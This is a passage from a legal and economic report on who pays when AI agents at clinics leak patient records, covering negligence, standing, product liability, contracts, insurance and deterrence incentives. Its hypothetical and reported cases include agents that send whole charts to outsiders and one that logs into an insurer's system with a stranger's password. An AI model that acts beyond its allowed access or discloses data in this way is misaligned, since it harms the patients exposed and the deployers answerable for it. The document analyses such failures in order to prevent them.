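The patient can still use HIPAA to show what a careful clinic would have done. The leading case is the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014). Emily Byrne had told her clinic not to release her records to a former partner. He later subpoenaed her file in a paternity case, and the clinic sent it to the court, where he could read it, without warning her. The court held that HIPAA does not displace state negligence claims and that its rules can inform the standard of care, to the extent that providers commonly follow them.

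For our patient, the minimum necessary standard is good evidence that the agent should not have had access to the whole chart when it answered an employer. Some states treat a violation of other safety laws as negligence in itself, but courts often refuse to do that with HIPAA, reasoning that it would give patients the right to sue that Congress withheld.

Such claims can lead to large awards when the harm is personal and easy to understand. In 2014 an Indiana appeals court upheld an award of $1.44 million against Walgreens and one of its pharmacists, who had looked up the prescriptions of her husband's former girlfriend and told him about them.

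### Losses that negligence law may not cover

The patient's lost raise is a purely economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury to her body or damage to her property. Many states don't allow people to recover such losses in negligence suits, partly because a single careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money, and partly because businesses can divide financial risks by contract. The second reason is unconvincing here, since a patient has no real chance to negotiate over the clinic's software.

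Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took a narrower view of the rule in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after thieves stole the data of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect data it had required staff to hand over. Because that duty did not come from a contract, the employees could recover purely economic losses. Other courts have applied the rule strictly to data breaches, so whether the patient can recover for the raise may depend on which state she lives in.

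The counselling bill raises a different problem, because many states limit claims for emotional distress without physical injury. Some make an exception for relationships of trust, such as between doctor and patient. Her lawyer would probably add a claim for breach of confidentiality, which fits her case better than negligence because the wrong is the disclosure itself.

A patient who can show only that her data leaked is in a much worse position. Constangy's *"Cognizable damage" required for data breach claims* reports that a Massachusetts appeals court required "cognizable damage" when Ramon Cruceta sued his former employer for negligence after a ransomware attack exposed his personal information.

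### Standing in federal court

A federal court will hear a claim only if the claimant has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and serious criminals, and marked thousands of innocent people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez learned he was one of them when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

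A jury awarded more than $60 million against TransUnion to a class of 8,185 people, and an appeals court reduced the award to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them had standing to sue over their inaccurate files, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no one outside the company had received it during the period in question. The court compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the decision, objects that Congress had expressly given these people a right to sue and that a jury had found TransUnion at fault.

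The decision helps our patient, because the court listed the disclosure of private information among the harms that count as concrete. It hurts patients affected by "silent" access, because the agent's answer discloses nothing about them. Sending their data to the model developer in prompts may not count as disclosure either. The court noted that American courts have not necessarily treated disclosure to a company's printing vendor as publication in defamation cases, and a model developer working for the clinic is in a similar position.

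In failure A, a stranger has forty patients' files but may not have published them. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court held that people had standing to seek damages only if their driving licence numbers had appeared on the dark web. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2025), the court found that hackers merely having the numbers was not enough. The Supreme Court will not review the ruling because the parties settled (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026)).

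Medical files should be treated differently from licence numbers. Lawfare describes a 2023 case in which Judge Frank Easterbrook called a licence number neutral and contrasted it with medical details, which people regard as private. However, the traditional privacy tort requires disclosure to the public, and disclosure to one stranger does not meet that requirement. *TransUnion* requires only a close resemblance to a traditional harm, so the forty patients have a reasonable argument, but it might fail in the Fourth Circuit.

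State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and a patient suing her local clinic under state law would normally sue in state court. The federal rules matter more in class actions, which defendants can often move to federal court, though generally only if the claims total more than $5 million. Claims over a leak from one small clinic might not reach that amount, but claims over a leak from a vendor's shared memory that affected patients of a hundred clinics probably would.

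### Proof that this leak caused this harm

In *Santos-Pagán v. Bayamon Medical Center* (Montecalvo, 2026), a patient had a real injury but could not connect it to the hospital. Attackers had reached the data of 522,493 patients in 2019. Betzaida Santos Pagán later discovered that somebody had opened a mobile phone account in her name, and she spent about $800 repairing her credit score. The First Circuit accepted that this was a concrete injury, but dismissed the case for three reasons:

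- She did not say when the account was opened, and she may have discovered it more than four years after the attack.
- She did not claim to have been careful with her data elsewhere, so the fraudster could have got it from another source.
- She did not show that the hospital held the kind of information needed to open a phone account.

The court contrasted her case with one in which a false tax return was filed about a year after a breach and the victim said she had always stored her documents securely. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) mentions a Michigan case in which the claimants' injuries were traceable enough to the breach for standing, but the court still dismissed the case because they had not adequately alleged causation. In August 2026 a Maryland judge dismissed a suit against a health technology company because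 none of the 17 named claimants had tied a harm to its breach (Mealey's, *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026)).

An agent's leak should be easier to trace than a hack, since the log may record which file went to which address and when. But the log belongs to the clinic or the vendor, and the patient usually can't demand it until her case has survived a motion to dismiss. The trial court refused Santos Pagán's request to gather evidence on jurisdiction. Our patient is in a better position because she knows who read her chart, but she still has to prove that the manager would otherwise have promoted her. An email in which he mentions her drinking would help her more than anything in the agent's log.

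### Whether an agent is a defective product

Product liability would let the patient sue the vendor or the model developer without having to show that the clinic was careless. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Although product liability is called "strict", this test is close to negligence.

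The patient would have decent evidence of an alternative design. Guo and colleagues found that the same model leaked in fewer tasks when it ran in one company's software than in another's. She could also point to agents that cannot attach a file without someone's approval.

A person suing under product liability law would first have to show that the agent is a product. Courts have traditionally reserved product liability for physical goods and treated custom software as a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages. The parties later agreed to settle, so the question never reached an appeals court. The Next Web notes that it is still unsettled whether courts will treat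 an autonomous agent as a defective product.

Winning that argument might gain the patient little, because American product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Injury from a wrong dose given by an agent would easily qualify, but a promotion lost because of a leaked chart is a purely economic loss.

New Jersey legislators want to remove the first obstacle with Assembly Bill A5607, which would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill has been in committee since 19 October 2026. It concerns injury to "a user", so it might not help a patient whose clinic used the agent.

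### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The vendor counts as the agent's manufacturer, and the model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

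A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its cybersecurity. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

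People can claim compensation under the directive for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A patient whose own agent deletes her family photographs can claim the cost of recovering them. If the Spanish clinic's agent deletes patient files, the clinic cannot claim under the directive, because it isn't a natural person and uses the files professionally.

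A privacy violation or a purely economic loss does not by itself create liability under the directive, so failures A, B and C mostly fall outside it. However, personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised psychological harm. A patient with a diagnosed anxiety disorder caused by the leak could argue that she is claiming for the illness and not the loss of privacy. Otherwise she would rely on the GDPR's right to compensation.

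A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A Spanish patient who sues a vendor for negligence therefore has to rely on national rules of proof.

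### A New York bill for conduct that no user intended

One American bill addresses the case in which an agent does something that neither its user nor its vendor wanted. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Assembly Bill A8833, would make developers of the largest models strictly liable to people who were not using the model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would be liable if:

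- the model caused an injury that would count as harm in an ordinary negligence claim,
- its conduct would have been negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done the same, and
- neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

If an offence or tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the model had the state of mind a person acting that way would have had. That would remove the main obstacle in failure D, because a person who used a stranger's password to enter an insurer's system would obviously have done so intentionally. The insurer would still need to show a loss that negligence law recognises.

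The bill is less strict than it sounds. The developer has a defence if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if it merely performed worse than the user expected in a way that would not be wrongful in a human. The developer's liability is therefore much like an employer's liability for its staff.

The third condition also means that the developer is no longer strictly liable once the clinic or vendor could reasonably have anticipated the conduct. Studies of leaking agents could therefore have the odd effect of ending that liability, because they make leaks easier to anticipate. Our patient would then be back to suing the clinic for negligence.

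The Assembly referred the bill to its science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), and it was still there in late February. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, a legislator will have to reintroduce it.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives: immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and schemes that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. A no-fault scheme would suit our patient best because she could skip most of the arguments above, though someone would still have to decide how much compensation to award for the disclosure of an addiction.

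### Moving the loss along the chain

If the patient wins, the clinic will want its vendor to pay, and the vendor will want the model developer to pay. Three kinds of contract term largely determine how much of the loss each can pass on. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other. A disclaimer excludes particular promises or kinds of loss.

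*Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks* (Gelpí, 2025) involved a chain much like the clinic's. Zoll, a medical device company, bought email services from Fusion, which used Barracuda's archiving technology. A breach at Barracuda in 2018 exposed patient data, and Zoll paid to settle its customers' class action. Fusion's insurer, Axis, later took over Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda and lost on all of them.

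Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, so it relied on equitable indemnification, which lets a blameless party recover what it had to pay for somebody else's wrong. The First Circuit held that this applies only where the law makes one party responsible for the other's actions, as with an employer and employee. Barracuda was "an independent contractor's independent contractor". A model developer would have the same defense to a claim by the clinic.

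Fusion's contract with Barracuda required Fusion to put suitable limits on liability into its customer contracts, but its contract with Zoll had none. Axis argued that Barracuda had waived this requirement by never using its right to audit Fusion's contracts, but the court disagreed. A vendor can therefore lose its claim against a model developer because its contract with a clinic doesn't limit liability.

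A direct contract makes a big difference. Claims Journal (2026) contrasts *Axis* with a February 2026 Delaware Supreme Court case about Blackbaud, which hosted donor data for charities. After a ransomware attack, Blackbaud gave its customers a "toolkit" for investigating the breach themselves. The customers hired investigators, and their insurers paid and then sued Blackbaud. The court let the claims proceed because the customers had contracts with Blackbaud and the insurers had adequately alleged a breach of those contracts.

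Published terms tend to protect the supplier. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms excluded indirect losses and limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic promised to defend customers against third-party claims only if they concerned intellectual property. OpenAI's consumer terms at that time limited its liability to the greater of $100 and a year's payments, so a person paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* warns of healthcare vendors' contracts for note-taking software with indemnity disclaimers so broad that they essentially eliminate the vendor's liability.

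### Dividing a $2 million loss

Suppose an agent sends all 4,000 patients' files to a stranger, and the clinic spends $2 million on settlements, lawyers, investigators and notices, or $500 per patient. The clinic pays the vendor $60,000 a year and has a cyber insurance policy with a $1 million limit. Assume that the vendor broke its contract, that all the losses qualify under it, and that the vendor pays before the insurer does. Ignoring the deductible, the result depends on the contract:

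| Vendor's liability to the clinic | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Clinic pays | Clinic pays if its policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 12 months' fees | $60,000 | $1,000,000 | $940,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Separate $500,000 cap for data leaks | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The amount in the last row depends on the vendor's ability to pay. If the vendor pays the model developer $300,000 a year and their contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, the vendor can pass on at most $300,000 of its $2 million. It can do so only if the developer broke a promise, and developers rarely promise that a model will follow its instructions.

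The clinic may recover less than the table suggests if its contract excludes indirect losses, because the vendor will say that notices and legal fees are indirect. An article by lawyers in Claims Journal argues that the Blackbaud ruling supports treating such costs as foreseeable contract damages. The patient never signed the contract, so its terms don't bind her. She can sue the vendor for the full amount if she can show that it owed her a duty.

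### Insurance for what agents do

The outcome in the last column of the table is a real possibility. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies, covering claims based on almost any use of AI. Under wording like that, a clinic could have no cover even if its agent only drafted the email.

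The general liability exclusions probably matter less for leaks than they appear to, because many general liability policies have excluded the disclosure of confidential information since 2014. The clinic's cyber policy matters more. Many cyber policies cover accidental disclosures as well as attacks, but a policy that requires a security failure might not cover failure B, where nobody broke in. Coverage for failure D is even less certain, because insurers commonly exclude illegal acts. The clinic would argue that it never intended the intrusion, which is also its best defence under the hacking statutes.

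Other insurers explicitly cover some AI risks. The cyber insurer Coalition added wording in 2024 to confirm that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard.

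A clinic that buys any of this cover has to describe its safeguards accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and both sides agreed to treat the policy as void. A clinic could make a similar mistake if it says it restricts access to patient files but its agent uses a login that opens every chart.

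## Whether liability gives anyone reason to contain agents

A clinic that limits what its agent can open and send has to pay for those limits, and the agent usually gets slower. Liability should make this worthwhile, because a clinic that expects leaks to cost it enough will prevent them. The argument has five premises:

1. Whoever pays for a leak can control the agent's containment.
2. Somebody finds out about the leak.
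3. The sanction grows with the harm.
4. Better containment lowers the expected sanction.
5. The liable party cannot pass the loss on.

A failure of one premise can undo the rest. A heavy fine deters nobody if the regulator never hears about the leak.

### How much a firm will spend

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning for crime in 1968, and legal economists such as Steven Shavell later developed it for accidents. A firm's expected liability is:

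probability of harm × probability of a sanction × size of the sanction

A firm that wants to keep its costs down spends more on containment as long as each added dollar cuts its expected liability by more than a dollar. Suppose a clinic has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would do $1 million of harm. If it always had to pay for the harm in full, it would spend up to $10,000 a year to remove the risk. If only one leak in ten led to a sanction equal to the harm, it would spend only up to $1,000, and the sanction would have to be ten times the harm to restore the original incentive. In general, the right sanction equals the harm divided by the probability that a leak leads to a sanction. Compensation under the GDPR can't be raised this way, because it may not exceed the patient's damage.

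The clinic's incentives also depend on the standard of liability. Strict liability gives it a reason to ask whether an agent should do the task at all. Under negligence, it has a strong reason to take reasonable care but none to do more, so if a court underestimates what containment can achieve, the clinic will do too little to contain the agent.

The existing regimes differ on three of the premises:

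| Regime | Do leaks come to light? | Does the sanction grow with the harm? | Does containment lower liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Mainly if the organisation reports itself | Weakly, because of annual caps | Yes, through lower penalty tiers |
| GDPR fines | Mainly if the controller reports itself | Partly, but turnover sets the ceiling | Yes, because a fine requires fault |
| GDPR compensation | If the patient hears of the leak | Yes, with the number of people who claim | Only partly when the clinic's own agent sent too much |
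| SEC record-keeping rules | Through examinations and investigations | No, since no client needs to suffer harm | Only if it keeps the agent on archived channels |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Through complaints and press reports | Weakly, because a first offence rarely brings a fine | Yes, because the test weighs costs against harm |
| Hacking statutes | Often only if the intruder's operator speaks up | Partly, through the victim's losses | Hardly, because carelessness is not enough for liability |
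| Negligence | If the patient can trace the leak | Yes, for losses the law compensates | Yes |

The hacking statutes provide the weakest incentive to contain agents, because they give a deployer almost no reason to improve containment if it never intended its agent to break in.

### Leaks that regulators never examine

HHS figures allow an estimate of the chance of a sanction under HIPAA. According to the Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, organisations reported 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected 500 or more people, and HHS opened an investigation into every one. It closed 785 breach investigations that year, including older ones. Twelve of them, about 1.5%, ended in a payment, averaging about $651,000.

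Organisations also reported 74,299 smaller breaches, which affected 340,618 people in total, or fewer than five per breach on average. HHS opened two investigations into them. Unauthorised access or disclosure made up 94% of these breaches, and examples include test results sent to the wrong patient and files attached to the wrong record. An agent that sends extra pages to an insurer, or puts one patient's debts in another's letter, makes the same kind of mistake. HHS therefore almost never investigates the leaks that agents seem most likely to cause.

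A patient can complain to HHS, but her odds are not much better. HHS resolved 28,228 complaints in 2024, and nine ended in payments, according to the Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. Several of the nine were about patients who could not get their own records. HHS started no audits that year because it lacked the money. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Outlook* lists 130 financial penalties in roughly the Privacy Rule's first twenty years.

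These figures cover only what organisations noticed and reported. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's late email.

### Payments per person

HHS does not set its payments in proportion to the number of people affected:

| Case | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota (2024) | 10,229 | $500,000 | $48.88 |
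| Cascade Eye and Skin Centers (2024) | 291,000 | $2,500,000 | $8.59 |
| Bryan County Ambulance Authority (2024) | 14,273 | $90,000 | $6.31 |
| Providence Medical Institute (2024) | 85,000 | $240,000 | $2.82 |
| Four settlements of April 2026, combined | More than 427,000 | $1,165,000 | $2.73 |
| MMG Fusion (2026) | About 15 million | $10,000 | $0.0007 |

*OCR's April Ransomware Settlements* (Brown, 2026) gives the combined figures for April 2026. Cascade's breach affected about 28 times as many people as the plastic surgeons' breach, but Cascade paid only five times as much. MMG Fusion paid less than a tenth of a cent per person because HHS took its finances into account. That may have been humane, but it meant a company with few assets and millions of records had little to fear financially.

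This pattern arises partly because a settlement is generally a reduced percentage of the possible penalty, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, and usually comes with a corrective plan that costs money to carry out. The payment also depends on how badly the organisation behaved, which has no fixed relation to the number of files it held. But this weakens deterrence, because a clinic saves very little in expected fines by giving its agent access to 400 files instead of 4,000.

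The payments also come late. The plastic surgeons reported their breach in July 2017 and settled in May 2024. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100,000 payment due in seven years is worth about $71,000 today. An office manager may also not expect to still be in the job by then.

### Costs that don't come from a regulator

A firm that leaks data also pays for investigators, lawyers, notices and sometimes credit monitoring, and these costs can outweigh the fine. The best-known figures are old. A working version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites the retailer TJX, which reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or almost $4 per record. ChoicePoint, a data broker, paid $26 million in fines and fees after a breach involving 163,000 people, or about $160 each.

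Lost business is harder to count and may be small. TJX's quarterly profits were up 47% a year after it disclosed the breach. Romanosky and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which share prices fell 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and then recovered. A clinic has no share price, and a patient may not want to leave a doctor she likes over a billing software mistake, though she might well leave if the mistake revealed her drinking to her employer.

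### The clinic's sums

The American clinic has 4,000 patients and sends 2,000 attachments a year. The table compares the cost of two kinds of leak if the clinic does nothing to contain its agent. Asterisks mark assumed figures.

| | Surplus pages sent to insurers | Every file sent to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per year | 4* | 0.02* |
| Chance that the clinic finds out | 50%* | 80%* |
| Claims, lawyers and notices per known leak | $900* | $2,000,000* |
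| Lost custom per known leak | $200* | $200,000* |
| Chance that HHS obtains a payment after a report | 2 in 74,299 | 12 in 785 |
| Size of that payment | $100,000* | $100,000* |
| **Expected cost per year** | **$2,205** | **$35,224** |

The figure of 2 in 74,299 errs on the high side because it counts both of HHS's investigations of small breaches as if they had ended in a payment. Even with that figure, expected payments to HHS make up only $5 of the first total and $24 of the second. If every reported leak of all the files led to a $100,000 payment, the expected payment would still be only $1,600 a year. Almost all of the clinic's incentive comes from lawsuits, response costs and patients who leave.

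Now suppose that the clinic can buy three measures, whose costs and effects are also assumptions:

- **A sending limit**, which stops the agent from emailing more than one patient's records at a time. It costs $2,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a mass leak from 2% to 0.5%, which saves $26,418.
- **Better protection for the vendor's logs**, through which most of the remaining mass leaks would happen. It costs $4,000 and cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.25%, which saves $4,403.
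- **A receptionist who checks every attachment.** This costs $5,000 and catches nearly all the surplus pages, which saves at most $2,205.

The clinic should buy the sending limit at once, and protecting the logs is also worth the money, though only just. Having the receptionist check attachments would cost the clinic more than it saves, because so few of these leaks lead to a claim. Skipping that check would still be negligent under Judge Hand's formula.

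Insurance and contracts can remove the clinic's financial reason to protect its logs. If the clinic has a $1 million policy and its vendor's liability is capped at $60,000, the clinic pays $940,000 of a $2 million loss. Its expected cost from mass leaks falls from $35,224 to $18,264 a year. The sending limit still saves $13,698, but protecting the logs now saves only $2,283, which no longer covers its cost. An insurer could restore the incentive by charging less to clinics that protect their logs, if it can check that they do.

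The vendor has a weaker incentive to fix the log problem. Suppose it serves 1,000 such clinics and could fix the problem at all of them for $200,000 a year. Without the fix, the clinics would have 2.5 extra mass leaks a year and discover two of them. Those two would cost the clinics $4.4 million, but the vendor would owe only $120,000 under its contracts. Unless it fears direct lawsuits, HHS penalties or losing customers, it has no financial reason to make the fix.

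### Evidence from breach-notification laws

All of this assumes that firms calculate what liability could cost them and act on it. The largest body of evidence on whether they do concerns the laws that require American firms to tell people about data breaches, which every state had by 2018. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says these laws should make firms more careful because firms want to protect their reputation and sales and to avoid lawsuits, but it calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

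The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used the fact that states adopted disclosure laws at different times. It compared identity thefts reported to the FTC between 2002 and 2009 in states with and without a law, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. The working version estimated a 5.7% reduction (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and found no larger effect from stricter laws.

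The researchers could not tell whether firms had improved their security or whether notified consumers had protected themselves. Many consumers did nothing. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, and in another survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, separated the laws into their parts and followed them over about twenty years. For each state that adopted a provision, the method builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other states that had similar rates of identity theft beforehand. The estimated effects on reported identity theft were:

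- a fall of about 10% where firms had to notify state regulators,
- a fall of about 10% where the duty extended to encrypted data,
- a fall of 3% to 5% from a basic duty to notify consumers or from a right to sue,
- a rise of about 5% where firms had to disclose even breaches they judged to be low-risk.

The first result suggests that telling someone with power to act matters more than telling the victim. That is hard to reconcile with how HHS handles small breaches, since it receives huge numbers of reports and then doesn't pursue them. The last result is a reason not to require a notice for every surplus page an agent sends, although Kesari's data can't establish why the increase happened.

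Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that they do. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant reduction, and also that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weak IT controls. Both compare changes over time between firms or states with and without a law. Firms disclose more breaches once a law requires it, so in such studies breaches may seem to increase even if security improves. For that reason, Romanosky and colleagues counted identity thefts instead of breaches.

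None of this applies directly to agents. Identity theft requires details such as Social Security numbers, which agents leaked less often than bookings or preferences in Guo and colleagues' tests. Nobody will report an identity theft if an insurer reads about a patient's depression, so a law could prevent thousands of such disclosures without changing the identity theft statistics.

### Hospitals and websites

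Research on hospitals is closer to the clinic's situation. Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 American hospitals over five years and compared security investments made before a breach with those made in response to one. Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that the proactive investments were associated with fewer security failures and were more cost-effective. But the benefit was smaller when outside pressure forced the investment than when hospitals made it voluntarily. Hospitals that invest early may have better managers, which would explain part of the difference.

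*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a smaller study, supports the same conclusion. It used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how security and compliance affect each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, compliance had no effect on actual security. The study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perceptions, so the result suggests that a hospital's confidence in its compliance is a poor predictor of whether it will leak data. It does not show that the law's requirements are useless.

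Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) offer the explanation that some hospitals adopt security measures symbolically and others substantively, which affects how much they benefit. Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) summarises their finding that more IT security does not equate to fewer breaches. A symbolic measure for an agent might be a page of privacy instructions in its settings, which would look good on record but, judging by Staab and colleagues' results, change very little.

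In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology companies used by more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR became enforceable, the websites' use of these companies fell by 15% for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most. This is good evidence that firms cut the number of companies that receive personal data when they expect enforcement, and increase it again when they stop expecting it. The finding may not carry over to agents, because a regulator can't see from outside how many charts an agent can open, as it can with the outside companies a website loads.

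Nobody seems to have measured whether the threat of liability changes how firms contain agents. The leak studies of 2026 show what agents do in tests, but the agents' operators faced no lawsuits or fines.

### Containment that the law rewards

Liability can still point firms towards the right precautions, even where it gives them too little reason to buy them. Most of the measures that AEPD recommends for agents correspond to duties that already exist:

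| Measure | Example at the clinic | Legal standards that reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | The agent can open only the record it needs for the current task | HIPAA's minimum necessary and access control standards, GDPR Article 25, the FTC's Safeguards Rule |
| Approved recipients | The agent can send data only to listed addresses and services | HIPAA's business associate agreements, GDPR Article 28 |
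| Separated memory | Each patient's data stay in their own compartment | HIPAA's limits on use, the GDPR's limits on purpose |
| Logs that somebody reads | Software flags unusual lookups and a manager examines them | HIPAA's audit controls, the controller's burden of proof under the GDPR |
| Human approval | A receptionist approves each medical attachment | Negligence, and the cost-benefit test for unfairness |

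Narrow access brings the greatest legal benefit because, under almost every regime, it reduces the number of leaks, the size of each leak and the clinic's apparent fault. AEPD describes it as a "need to know" policy for each task, and adds that the clinic must first catalogue its data, because software can't restrict access to addiction records if nobody has labelled them. A list of approved recipients would also have prevented the upload to the free translation website. A brokerage gets a similar benefit under Rule 17a-4 if its list contains only services that its archive captures.

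The law rewards logging less consistently. In 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights found organisations that reviewed no records of system activity, and others that reviewed them only after a breach. A clinic that reads its logs is less exposed to HHS enforcement and has better evidence for a GDPR case, but it will find leaks that it then has to report. For agents that do several jobs, AEPD suggests a useful compromise in which the language model keeps almost no record of the content it handles, and each job has its own log with its own rules on access and deletion.

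Human approval can easily become a formality. AEPD says a person should intervene before an agent takes an irreversible action, such as sending a communication, but it expects that person to have the authority to refuse, the information to judge and enough time for each decision. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer proposes. A receptionist who clicks "approve" 200 times in an hour creates a record of approval for each attachment but gives the clinic very little protection. For some risks, AEPD instead recommends automatic circuit breakers that stop an agent when it starts opening or sending data in bulk.

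American law has one explicit provision for leniency towards organisations with good security. In January 2021 Congress amended the HITECH Act so that HHS must consider whether an organisation has had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include standards and guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, practices that HHS and industry developed under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, and other programmes recognised in statutes or regulations. If the organisation can show this, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or accept milder settlement terms. HHS can't increase a penalty because an organisation lacks these practices. It expects evidence that the organisation uses them actively and consistently, so a policy document alone is not enough.

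This credit is sensible but gives little reason to contain agents. HHS decides how much credit a given practice earns, the credit does not protect the clinic from patients' lawsuits, and a clinic can qualify through general practices that do not specifically address injected instructions. In the clinic's calculation, the expected HHS payment for a mass leak was $24 a year, so even a complete waiver would save only that much. The chance to end an audit early is worth nothing in a year when HHS starts no audits.

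### Perverse effects

The most common substitute for containment is probably paperwork. HHS faults risk analyses so regularly in its settlements that a clinic may conclude it needs a better document, which it can buy from a consultant. The analysis is supposed to lead to containment, but describing a risk is much cheaper than removing it. HHS tries to prevent this by enforcing a separate duty to reduce the risks that an organisation identifies.

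Not looking for leaks can also save money. The clinic's expected cost from surplus pages was $2,205 a year if it discovered half of them. If it stopped reading the agent's logs and discovered only 10%, its expected cost would fall to $441, without preventing any leaks. HIPAA's diligence test for discovery and its duty to review logs should prevent this, but they work only if somebody later investigates, and HHS hardly ever investigates small breaches. It would be better to reward discovery directly, as HIPAA's 30-day grace period for corrections partly does.

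Developers face the same problem. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own records, and that search gave Australia grounds to consider prosecuting the company. A company that hadn't searched would have had better press. If the law punishes companies for what they find but not for failing to search, they will search less.

Heavy sanctions in one area can also draw money away from another. Morgan Stanley paid more than three times as much over missing messages as over its customers' exposed data. A compliance officer with a limited budget could reasonably decide to archive every prompt before spending money to protect the archive.

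Finally, liability may fall on someone who can't pay, whom economists call judgment-proof. If the clinic's assets are worth $300,000 and it has no insurance, a $2 million loss costs its owners no more than a $300,000 loss would, because the clinic closes in either case. They will then spend on containment as if $300,000 were the most they could lose. Raising the fine doesn't change this, but requiring insurance or making a richer company liable as well could.

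### Developers or deployers

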